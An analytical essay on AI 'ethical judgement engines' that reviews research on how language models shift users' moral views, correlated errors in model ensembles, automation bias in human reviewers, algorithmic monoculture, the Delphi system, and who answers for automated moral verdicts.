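In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two models. The participants discussed every dilemma with that model, typically for two or three exchanges, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone.

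The researchers measured deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. In ten of the dilemmas, causing harm leads to a better overall outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the harm isn't worth it even by its results, so both theories reject it. The standard method calculates the scores from how often a person rejects the harm:

utilitarian score = rejection rate when harm isn't worth it − rejection rate when it is

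deontological score = rejection rate when harm is worth it / (1 − utilitarian score)

For example, someone might reject 90% of the harms that aren't worth it and 50% of the harms that are. They would score 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for utilitarianism and 0.5 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.83 for deontology. A person can score high on both, and talking to a model can raise one score without lowering the other.

Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the deontological model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontology than people who had talked to the utilitarian model, who scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on utilitarianism. These effects are large enough that a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other about three times in four. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

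Lyu and colleagues call the decline slight, though the deontological difference fell by about two-fifths. They conclude that people had internalised the arguments, but the dilemmas were the same each time, so participants may have remembered their conclusions about those 20 cases without adopting a new way of thinking. This experiment had no group that talked to neither model, although random assignment makes it likely that the models caused the difference between the two groups.

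The second experiment addressed some of these problems. It had 274 American participants, including a control group that judged the dilemmas without a model. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the deontological model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. People who talked to the utilitarian model scored 0.67 higher on utilitarianism, with no significant change in deontology.

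Participants then gave their opinions on 11 proposed policies that the models had not been asked to discuss, including abortion freedom, compulsory organ donation and the torture of terrorists. The researchers estimated how much the change in moral inclination had altered these opinions. For the deontological model, they estimated that the change significantly reduced agreement with 10 of the policies and willingness to vote for each of the 11. The largest estimated drop, for abortion freedom, was about half a point on a seven-point scale. For the utilitarian model, the change had no significant effect on opinions of any policy.

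This suggests that a model's moral influence can spread beyond the cases it discusses, but it is weaker evidence than the change in scores. The analysis estimates the model's indirect effect on policy opinions through people's deontological scores. The researchers randomised which model each person talked to, but they could not randomise the scores. Religious people, for instance, might score higher on deontology and oppose abortion for other reasons.

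An ethical judgement engine would probably have less influence than these models did. The researchers instructed the models to argue for one theory, and participants spent a whole session debating with them. An engine that silently labels profiles can affect users only through what the software does for them, perhaps by making certain choices seem normal. No experiment has measured how much this changes people's morals, and the Cambridge results should not be treated as an estimate of it.

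### Can users correct their own profiles?

Migliarini and colleagues recognise that users may disagree with the engine. To address this, they propose the loop in which the user confirms, changes or rejects each reading. They expect this to give users more control and reduce the risk of a misaligned profile.

The loop could work well against wrong labels, because the user knows things about their motives that the engine doesn't. In the invented example, the engine mislabels 38% of the first user's acts. If the user corrects every mistake, the profile becomes 50/30/20. If they correct half of each type of mistake, it becomes 43.5/38.5/18, which at least puts consequences first. If they correct only a quarter, it is roughly 40/43/17, and duty still comes first.

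For consequences to rank first in the profile, the user must correct more than a third of the mistakes, or at least 127 for 1,000 acts. To find them, the user also has to review the labels that are correct. Most people will not do this for long, and if the software treats uncorrected labels as confirmed, the profile will drift back towards the engine's version.

Even attentive users may confirm readings that don't describe them. In another part of their study, Yun and colleagues had a model answer questions as if it were the participant, using different information each time. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing what it was based on. Answers based on their chats averaged between 4.80 and 4.95, but answers based on randomly chosen values still averaged between 3.35 and 3.70, slightly above "a little like me". Two participants explained that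 those answers were nice or general enough to fit almost anyone. Users would probably confirm a vague reading such as "you try to be fair to others" for the same reason.

A persuasive explanation can also change the user's mind about the answer. One participant had given 5 out of 6 to a statement about the importance of his country's security and stability. The model, answering for him, had given it 2, explaining that this was "not really something I think about". When he read this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The researchers interpret his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. In a confirm-or-reject loop, he might have approved the wrong entry, and the software would have recorded his approval as evidence that the entry was right.

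He may have been right to reconsider. Another participant realised that she had misread some of the survey questions, and a third thought she had chosen the middle of the scale out of habit. In a blind comparison, 5 of the 20 participants preferred the model's chart of their values to the one based on their own answers. Users' first answers are not always their best, so a developer can't assume that every change towards the model's answers is a mistake.

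The loop risks persuading users to adopt the model's morals, because they read its moral interpretation of their own behaviour, perhaps several times a day. Without the loop, the engine may still misdescribe users but has little opportunity to persuade them. Each explanation is only a sentence long, so its effect is probably far smaller than that of a debate, but the exposure could last for years. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*, co-written by two of the researchers who tested the interpreter, recommends eliciting people's ethics continuously because people change, but warns that using AI to do this could be too risky.

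This makes the loop's results hard to interpret. Suppose a user rejects 38% of the engine's readings in the first month and 10% a year later. The engine may have learned the user's values, the user may have adopted the engine's, or the user may have stopped reading. A developer couldn't tell which from the rejection rate alone.

A better loop would ask for the user's reason before showing the engine's reading. For the traveller, it could offer "I was in a hurry", "I don't mind tracking", "I couldn't find another option" and a space for something else. That reading couldn't influence the answer, though earlier ones could, and the answer would help to estimate M. To measure influence over a longer period, the developer could randomly choose some users who never see the engine's readings and compare how their stated reasons change with how other users' reasons change. To check whether users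 are paying attention, the software could occasionally show a randomly chosen reading and count how often they confirm it. It would then tell them the reading was random and discard their answer.

These measures should not prevent users from learning from the engine. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* compares editing a profile to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting one's principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Someone who sees "you put convenience before privacy" in their profile may decide that this is accurate but not want it to be. That would be a real change of values, and the profile should reflect it. The software should still keep the reason the user gave before seeing the engine's reading. If it overwrites that reason with a later one, neither the user nor an auditor can tell how much of the change followed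 the model's suggestion.

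## Does using several models, or a human reviewer, remove the risk?

If one model's moral leanings can end up in a user's profile, an obvious remedy is to ask several models, as Migliarini and colleagues recommend. None of their 16 models always gave the most common answer, and they argue that an ensemble (several models asked the same question) evens out such deviations. If the models agree, the software acts on the verdict and keeps a record for audit; otherwise, it escalates the case to a person.

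Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and for a human reviewer to help, the cases that need review must reach the reviewer, who must judge them independently.

### What independent judges could do

Suppose nine models each give the right verdict 80% of the time, where "right" means the verdict that the user would give on reflection. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one model's mistake on a case makes another's no more likely. A majority vote would then be right 98% of the time, and all nine would be wrong about once in two million cases (0.2⁹). Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows more generally that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as voters are added.

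Disagreement would also be an excellent alarm, because a model that went wrong would almost always have others to contradict it.

Both benefits shrink if the models tend to go wrong on the same cases. The correlation r measures this tendency, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Averaging n independent judgements divides the random variation (the variance) by n. If every pair of judges has correlation r, averaging divides it only by

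n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

so this is the number of independent judges that the n judges are worth. Sixteen models with r = 0.5 are worth 16/8.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation | 3 models | 9 models | 16 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 16 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

The total never exceeds 1/r, however many models a developer adds. Three models with r = 0.25 are worth slightly more than sixteen with r = 0.5.

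### How correlated are real models?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is not a moral question. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people.

The average correlation between the nine models was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

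The nine models were right on 90.9% of the items where they were unanimous, and the majority was right on 63.1% of the others, so escalating the split cases would at least send a reviewer the more doubtful ones. But 9.1% of the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the models' errors were independent. People share errors too, though fewer. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to four to six independent judges on tasks like these.

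Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when an older Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

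Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that helps to explain why variety achieves so little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two engines each approve 20% of the acts they should reject, and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.36, they will both approve 9.8% of those acts. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and keeping r at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A developer choosing a second model should therefore probably care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

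The researchers' measurements on 15 open-weight models support this. They used two methods to read the models' judgements of true-or-false claims from their internal states. With the first method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The software gives both models a claim and, separately, its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer "yes", this check caught 30% to 78% of shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't catch the rest, because two models that consistently accept the wrong claim and reject its opposite look the same as two models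 that are right.

### Shared morals and shared prejudices

There is less evidence about moral judgements, but it also shows models resembling one another. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues gave 500 short cases to people and several models in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for people.

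That gap is small, but the gap in agreement about reasons was much larger. For one group of cases, each model or person who judged an act wrong chose the relevant principles from a list of ten, such as harm or promise-keeping. On average, two of these models' choices overlapped by 0.69, where 1 means identical choices, and two people's by 0.42. Matching reasons are therefore weak confirmation of a verdict, since these models tend to give them anyway.

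*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries. People chose between answers to everyday chatbot requests. Some answers leaned towards tradition or security, and others towards secular reasoning or self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country. In English, all 21 models leaned towards the secular and self-expressive answers, and only 41% of people's scores were in the region that the models covered. In Hindi, some models leaned the other way. A language model did the scoring, with 80% to 91% accuracy on answers of known type, but errors of that size are unlikely to have made the 21 models look alike.

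Hiring is a closer parallel to an engine's verdicts. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open-weight models choose which of two applicants to call for an interview. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. If each model's preference had been an independent coin flip, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and 17.3% after it.

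Bone and colleagues attribute most of the extra agreement to the models getting better at spotting the same qualified applicants, not to demographic bias. But the trained models also shared a bias against older applicants, excluding 20.1% of them compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Counting votes can't distinguish agreement based on applicants' qualifications from agreement caused by a shared bias.

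### Correlated compared with what?

Models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to claims that models agree too much. They reanalysed two large sets of test results. When they added an estimate of each question's difficulty to the baseline, much of the apparent correlation between models disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

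However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If all the models share a weakness, this method classifies the questions it affects as hard, and the models look independent. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared once they added other companies' models. In the larger dataset, the models clustered more by developer than by what they were good at, and the researchers conclude that some of the similarity there is real. Kohli avoided the circularity by using disagreement among people to measure difficulty, and found that difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

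The choice of baseline matters less for escalation than for research, because a mistake that every model makes goes unnoticed whether the cause is similar training or a hard case. The baseline still matters for choosing a remedy, because a differently trained model would help with mistakes caused by similar training but perhaps not with those caused by hard cases.

### When the models agree and people don't

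Escalation is least reliable when models agree on a question that divides people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compared how people and models split over moral dilemmas. A council of several models came closest to people's views, with an average gap of 22 percentage points, against 25 for the best single models. But on the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the council's gap was about 30 points. If people split 50–50, a gap of that size means the council splits 80–20, so software that escalates only below 75% agreement would go ahead without asking anyone.

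In several of the contested kidney cases, a program that followed the majority of models would have gone against most people's judgement without raising an alarm. A stricter rule that escalated a case whenever any model dissented might have caught some of them. The choice between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker would have raised an alarm more easily, because the models in Dickerson and colleagues' study disagreed about whether age or drinking should take priority.

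Asking one model for several views may work better than asking several models for one view each. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one, compared with 60% when they asked the model for four answers representing diverse values. An engine could similarly ask for the best case for each verdict. But a model can also write a case against handing in a lost wallet, so the software would still need some estimate of how many people hold each view to avoid escalating everything.

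### One algorithm deciding everywhere

If most software used the same engine, or several that behaved alike, the result would be an algorithmic monoculture, a term borrowed from the practice of planting a single crop. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors argue that this can shut people out altogether. A job applicant rejected by one firm's algorithm can apply to another firm, but that doesn't help if every firm uses the same algorithm.

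Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person, a given candidate has a one in three chance of getting no job, whether or not the firms share a ranking. With a shared ranking, the candidate comes last, and so gets no job, in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. With separate rankings, the candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs. By the same reasoning, the 17.3% in the hiring study doesn't mean that more people would be out of work, because that study had no fixed number of jobs.

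This reply depends on scarcity, but an engine can approve any number of requests. Hedden and Raghavan themselves give film awards as an exception. Every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking probably would leave more people out. An engine's approvals are more like awards than jobs. If every shopping assistant blocks a lawful but unusual purchase, the buyer has no other assistant to use, and nobody else gains an approval.

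They find that agency, people's ability to influence their own outcomes, counts both for and against a shared algorithm. A shared algorithm gives people fewer chances to improve and try elsewhere, but those chances mostly benefit people with time and money. A single algorithm may also be easier to game, although one that averaged several different assessments would be harder to game. For an ethical judgement engine, gaming seems the more serious concern, since a seller who found wording that got past the shared check could use it on every customer.

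Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. In their hiring simulations, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms sharing one algorithm of the same quality. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate ones did best, which is their main reason for thinking that monoculture can be repaired. But the simulated algorithms made independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan admit is implausible. With correlations like those Kohli measured, averaging would recover much less of the lost information.

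Hedden and Raghavan also prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are less likely to end up wrong about which of two options is better than a single group that shares all its information. In their model, people repeatedly choose whichever option has done better so far. If everyone shares the same information, an early run of bad luck can put them all off the better option, and nobody tries it again. In ethics, the equivalent would be a harmless new practice that every engine rejects at first, so nobody finds out it is harmless. This is less likely on real platforms, because they experiment and some users ignore recommendations. Overall, Hedden and Raghavan think monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, though they argue mainly from hiring.

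### Does the reviewer judge the case or the verdict?

A human reviewer could supply the independence the models lack. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of research on how people and machines interact, covers both automation bias and the opposing tendency, a reluctance to accept a machine as a moral decision-maker. One might hope this reluctance would keep a reviewer from simply agreeing with the engine.

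Experiments suggest that a human reviewer does not remove the risk, because an AI's answer can sway the reviewer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) asked 165 people to judge 18 moral dilemmas, some alone and others after hearing scripted answers. The answers came from six actors on a video call, from a supposed AI with a robotic voice, or from the same AI with a sentence or two of reasons. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what people normally think. The average distance between participants' answers and a reference answer was 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The researchers conclude that an AI that gives reasons sways people about as much as a human majority does.

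The measure of conformity is confusing, however. Venerina and colleagues count closeness to the reference answers as conformity, but they write that they derived those answers from the people who judged alone, whose views the script was meant to contradict. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) supports the general conclusion, but not the idea that reasons play a role. In its experiment, ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five shifted people's judgements with or without an argument.

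Neither experiment tested professional reviewers, or people who could see that several models disagreed. Seeing the models disagree might encourage reviewers to think for themselves, or they might side with the majority. The safest design is to show reviewers the case without any verdicts, record their judgement, and only then reveal the models' answers. Reviewers also need more than the one-sentence summary the models received.

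### A day's work at different thresholds

The threshold for escalation determines how much work reviewers get. A rule that escalated anything below 90% agreement on the verdict would escalate none of the four scenarios with published figures in the 16-model study. A rule that required unanimity would escalate two of them, including the small donation to Wikipedia.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, sixteen models judge 100,000 cases a day. They are unanimous on 70,000, and 2% of those verdicts are wrong. Another 15,000 cases split 15–1 or 14–2 (10% wrong), 10,000 split between 13–3 and 11–5 (25% wrong), and 5,000 are closer still (45% wrong). A human reviewer spends two minutes on each case, about as long as people took per scenario in the Exosoul questionnaire, and so handles 180 cases in six hours.

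| Escalate if the split is | Cases for review | Reviewers needed | Wrong verdicts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| (never escalate) | 0 | 0 | 7,650 |
| 10–6 or closer | 5,000 | 28 | 5,400 |
| 13–3 or closer | 15,000 | 84 | 2,900 |
| anything but unanimous | 30,000 | 167 | 1,400 |

The figures in the last column hold only if reviewers never make a mistake. If they instead go along with a wrong majority 40% of the time, 1,900 more wrong verdicts get through at the middle threshold, for a total of 4,800. The company would then be paying 84 reviewers for a result only slightly better than 28 could achieve if they judged independently.

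The user is the best reviewer for an ethical profile. If a user's software handles 50 such cases a day, the same three thresholds would result in about 3, 8 or 15 questions for the user. If each question takes two minutes to answer, the strictest threshold would take half an hour a day.

No threshold catches the 1,400 unanimous mistakes. If the models were wrong in 9.1% of unanimous cases, as in Kohli's language task, there would be 6,370, more than all the other mistakes combined. The company could find out which figure is closer by sending reviewers a random 1% of the unanimous cases without showing them the models' verdicts. That is 700 cases a day, or work for four people. They would find about 14 mistakes a day if the true rate were 2%, and about 64 if it were 9.1%.

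## Should ethical interpretation be delegated, and who answers for it?

A company that finds 14 wrong verdicts in a day's sample has to decide what it owes the people affected. It may also have to explain why it let software make the judgement at all. Better accuracy would help with that, but some objections to delegation apply even to an engine that is nearly always right.

### Is refusing to delegate neutral?

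The case for delegation is that software already acts for people and can't ask them about every moral question that comes up. If it doesn't interpret their ethics, it has to follow a default chosen by its vendor, which also reflects a moral view. Refusing to delegate is therefore not neutral, so people may as well have software that tries to work out what they would want.

Software acts for people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the "harness", the code around a model that keeps it reasoning, acting and observing the results until a task is complete, with no person guiding each step. Such a program can encounter a cookie banner while booking a flight.

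Software can act in morally charged situations without making moral judgements. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues give the example of a seat belt, which prevents injuries without understanding ethics. The ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins made a similar point in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). Similarly, software can follow a fixed rule to reject optional cookies without making a moral judgement.

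Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that an agent has to reason about ethics on the spot unless developers confine it so tightly that they can foresee every ethical consideration and settle the conflicts in advance. This is a good argument for giving a general-purpose assistant an ethical judgement engine, but a much weaker one for giving an engine to software that only books flights.

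Asking users every time is impractical, but people who can't answer fifty questions a day can still set a few standing rules. Their lack of time is therefore a reason to let software apply their rules, and to let it interpret their ethics only where those rules are vague or don't cover the case.

Defaults embed moral views, as when a browser accepts all cookies unless the user objects. But a fixed default is the same for everyone, so users can learn what it is, journalists can criticise it, and a regulator can tell the company to change it. An engine's moral stance is harder to challenge because it can be seen only across many verdicts and may change with the next update.

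The argument also depends on the engine following the user's ethics better than a simpler alternative would, a premise its supporters tend to leave out. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, one small statistical model fitted to everybody's choices predicted those choices far better than the language models did. Those language models date from 2024 and 2025, and a better engine could outperform the simpler alternative. Until one does, the moral content of defaults is mainly a reason to choose them carefully and let users change them.

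### Does it matter who does the thinking?

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. She couldn't explain it to anyone, or work out what it implies about leather shoes. Hills thinks this understanding matters because people need it to act for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others.

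David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that moral mistakes often hurt other people. If I insist on using my own judgement when a friend's is more reliable, I expose others to greater risk for the sake of my moral independence.

Enoch's reply is strong when somebody else could suffer and there is good evidence that the adviser is more reliable. It helps less in soft ethics, because an engine may be good at predicting how much the traveller values privacy but cannot be a better authority on it than the traveller.

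Delegation also differs from deference. Eleanor ends up with a belief about meat, whereas a traveller whose software handles cookie banners may never form a view about tracking. That could be worse than deferring, or harmless, since few people learn much about ethics from answering cookie banners over and over. The loss is more serious if the same software decides whether to tell a friend an awkward truth.

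In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), the bioethicist Larry Churchill argues that reasoning is only part of ethics. People also need emotion, imagination, memory and good habits, which together form an "ethical sensibility" that alerts them to ethical problems. Developing this sensibility takes time and correction by mentors, and unlike music and mathematics, "ethics has no prodigies". A machine could reason very well and still fail to notice an ethical issue.

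Researchers can test whether models notice morally relevant facts, though, and Kilov and colleagues found that some models from 2024 and 2025 did so about as well as ordinary people. Churchill's account may give more reason to worry about users than about machines. If ethical sensibility needs practice, people who hand over most of their small moral decisions will get less practice.

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018) proposes a program that takes the user's principles, applies them to a case using better information than the user has, and gives advice. The user still decides, and may understand their principles better afterwards. Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* treats whether to follow such advisers and whether to put them in charge as separate questions. An ethical judgement engine inside an automated pipeline is closer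 to being in charge than to giving advice.

### Delphi and the wisdom of crowds

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a model called Delphi online. Visitors typed in a situation and got a short moral judgement. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by paid online workers (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi answered that killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save a child was okay, and killing one to please a child was wrong.

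Delphi matched the crowdworkers on 92.8% of new examples from the same collection. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report 79.5% for GPT-4 on the same kind of test. Delphi reached 86.9% with a thousandth of the training examples, so most of the test cases were probably easy.

The public soon found harder questions for Delphi. It approved of genocide "if it creates jobs", and of practising the drums at 12:15 but not at 12:30. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children wasteful, but spending $15 million okay. Within days the site had a disclaimer, and shortly afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking a question.

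In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, first published in November 2021, Talat and colleagues mainly criticise the averaging of people's moral judgements. When many people guess the weight of an ox, their average can be very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argue that morality has no such verifiable answer, so an average of moral opinions only reflects the status quo. For example, majorities in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. A model trained on those people's judgements could inherit the prejudice and score highly on accuracy for reproducing it.

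They also think debate is part of what makes a society's ethics legitimate, because views on slavery and homosexuality changed only when people dissented from the majority. They describe norms built from existing judgements as "populism without democracy" because the model relies on majority opinion but nobody can take part or object. Better data would not fix this, so they call such models "unsafe at any accuracy".

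Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi only describes what people think. They compare it to the World Values Survey, whose researchers report moral opinions without endorsing them. They also reject the charge that a model built on conflicting judgements must be incoherent, since moral philosophers who use reflective equilibrium also start from conflicting judgements.

The makers have the better argument on inconsistency, though they accept that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in the way those philosophers require. The survey comparison is weaker. A survey might report that 70% of people disapprove of something, while Delphi's answer would be "it's wrong", which leaves out the other 30%. An engine makes this problem worse because once an if-statement uses the answer, a description of public opinion becomes an instruction, whatever the makers intended.

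Delphi's makers say it should not be an "independent moral authority" and that people should decide how to use it in automated decisions. But they also imagine it giving other AI systems an awareness of human values, which is close to what an ethical judgement engine would do.

Both sides use nearly the same analogy. Jiang and colleagues suggest to readers who believe in objective moral truth that averaging moral judgements might work like averaging guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. But a prejudice is an error that people share, so averaging doesn't remove it, just as averaging similar models in an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they share.

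Delphi's makers measured this problem by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of them, or about 105, but the rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements used "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the failures were therefore probably descriptions of an unfair world rather than approval of it, but a user who sees only the verdict can't tell which.

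Further training on 78,131 queries from the public, with answers corrected by crowdworkers, cut the 1.3% to 0.7%. Adding ten written moral principles improved Delphi's accuracy by 3.7% on situations chosen to make it fail, but reduced its accuracy by 2.0% on ordinary ones. Even so, the 2025 paper concludes that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday decisions.

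Delphi's makers released its training data and reported that the crowdworkers were mostly educated, white and American, so critics could find out whose moral judgements it was trained on. A developer who uses a commercial model today usually gets no comparable account of whose judgements shaped it. The complaint that nobody authorised the model's stance therefore applies more strongly to current commercial models than it did to Delphi.

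### What moral competence requires besides the right answer

Language models, like people, will probably give a wrong answer before long if they give right ones for bad reasons, according to a 2026 paper in *Nature*. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of its co-authors works, the paper argues that current tests can't show whether a model is morally competent. The paper also argues that such competence is probably the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale, for instance if hospitals relied on one to allocate organs.

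Snoswell and colleagues examined 69 studies of models' ethical abilities, published between 2020 and mid-2025, and counted what each one tested:

| Ability | Studies out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Reaching a verdict | 68 |
| Giving a justification | 33 |
| Weighing the morally relevant features of a case | 23 |
| Adjusting to a different moral outlook on request | 13 |
| Noticing that more information is needed | 3 |

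Nearly all the studies gave the model a short case in which somebody had already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. They judge that only one study used a raw stream of information. None checked whether a model's justification reflected how it had reached its verdict.

Three quarters of the studies scored verdicts against a reference answer. Snoswell and colleagues think this is usually a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. They would ask of a model what people in a diverse society ask of one another, which is to be reasonable. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes reasonable mistakes. Others can then predict how it will respond and take precautions.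 (The survey counts ten studies of whether verdicts fall within an acceptable range, but later describes that topic as "untouched".)

The idea of a reasonable mistake is useful for engines. Suppose an engine labels the traveller careless because the summary didn't mention that the "reject" button was missing. A sensible person could have made the same mistake, and a developer can prevent it by improving the summary. But nobody could have planned for the engine labelling the traveller careless because the flight was to Las Vegas.

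By this standard, the Exosoul prompt does not test most of moral competence, including whether a model notices that it needs to know more. The standard is harder to apply than a comparison with reference answers, because someone has to decide where the range of acceptable answers ends. That is also a moral decision, but a much smaller one than deciding every case, and a company can publish it.

### Do people accept moral judgements from a machine?

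In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two old models of the GPT-3.5 family. They showed the answers and the reasons for them to 153 other people, who said whether they agreed and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. The group that saw the older model's answers guessed correctly 64% of the time, and the group that saw the newer model's answers did so 71% of the time.

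People agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, regardless of who had written them. But in the most distressing dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others, they agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones, although this difference was significant only for the newer model. They seem to have liked some of the models' answers but assumed that people wrote them.

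The distrust extended beyond moral questions and was largest in the scenarios with no moral content (0.67 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 and 0.50 in the two kinds of moral dilemma). In the most distressing dilemmas, it was significant only among people who had seen the older model's answers. The direction of cause is also unclear, because participants judged for themselves who had written each answer and may have attributed some to a machine because they disliked them.

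Other experiments avoid this problem by controlling what people know about the source. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four studies of 2,604 people that compared human and artificial advisers. People trusted the artificial advisers less, and disliked utilitarian advice from either kind. Even when they agreed with an artificial adviser's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more often than they would with a human adviser.

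In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, American adults rated pairs of passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong, before they learned that GPT-4 had written one of each pair. The British Psychological Society reports that the 286 participants tended to rate the AI's passages as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy.

So people often like a machine's moral reasoning until they learn or suspect that it came from a machine. If a developer hides the source to avoid this reaction, users can't authorise the engine, because they don't know about it. Some distrust is also healthy, since fluent writing is poor evidence of a sound verdict. These studies measure how readily people accept or reject the judgements, not whether they are right to do so.

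### When the label is the decision

If the code blocks every purchase that the engine labels "unacceptable", the engine's interpretation decides the outcome. A developer could argue that the engine only interprets, as a laboratory reports a blood test, and that something else decides what to do. The comparison holds if the next step uses other information and sometimes goes against the label, as doctors do with test results.

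Developers can measure where their software falls between these extremes by taking all the cases with a given label and counting how often the software, or a person, departed from the standard response. If that happened in only 2 of 10,000 cases, the engine is making the decisions, even if the design documents describe its role differently. The profile is harder to assess because one label changes a score only slightly, but many labels together determine later choices.

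Someone must then answer for the result, and a model can't apologise or pay compensation. Talat and colleagues add that the crowdworkers whose judgements trained Delphi could answer for those judgements, but not for the new ones the model produced from them. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap". When a machine learns to behave in ways its makers could not predict, nobody seems to have had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

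The usual reply is that somebody chose to connect the model to the if-statement and could have tested it first. Snoswell and colleagues take this view, tracing blame for a model's failures to its user or developer. That seems right in principle, but in practice the model's provider, the app's developer, the company that runs the app and the user who accepted the terms can all blame one another. They therefore need to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong.

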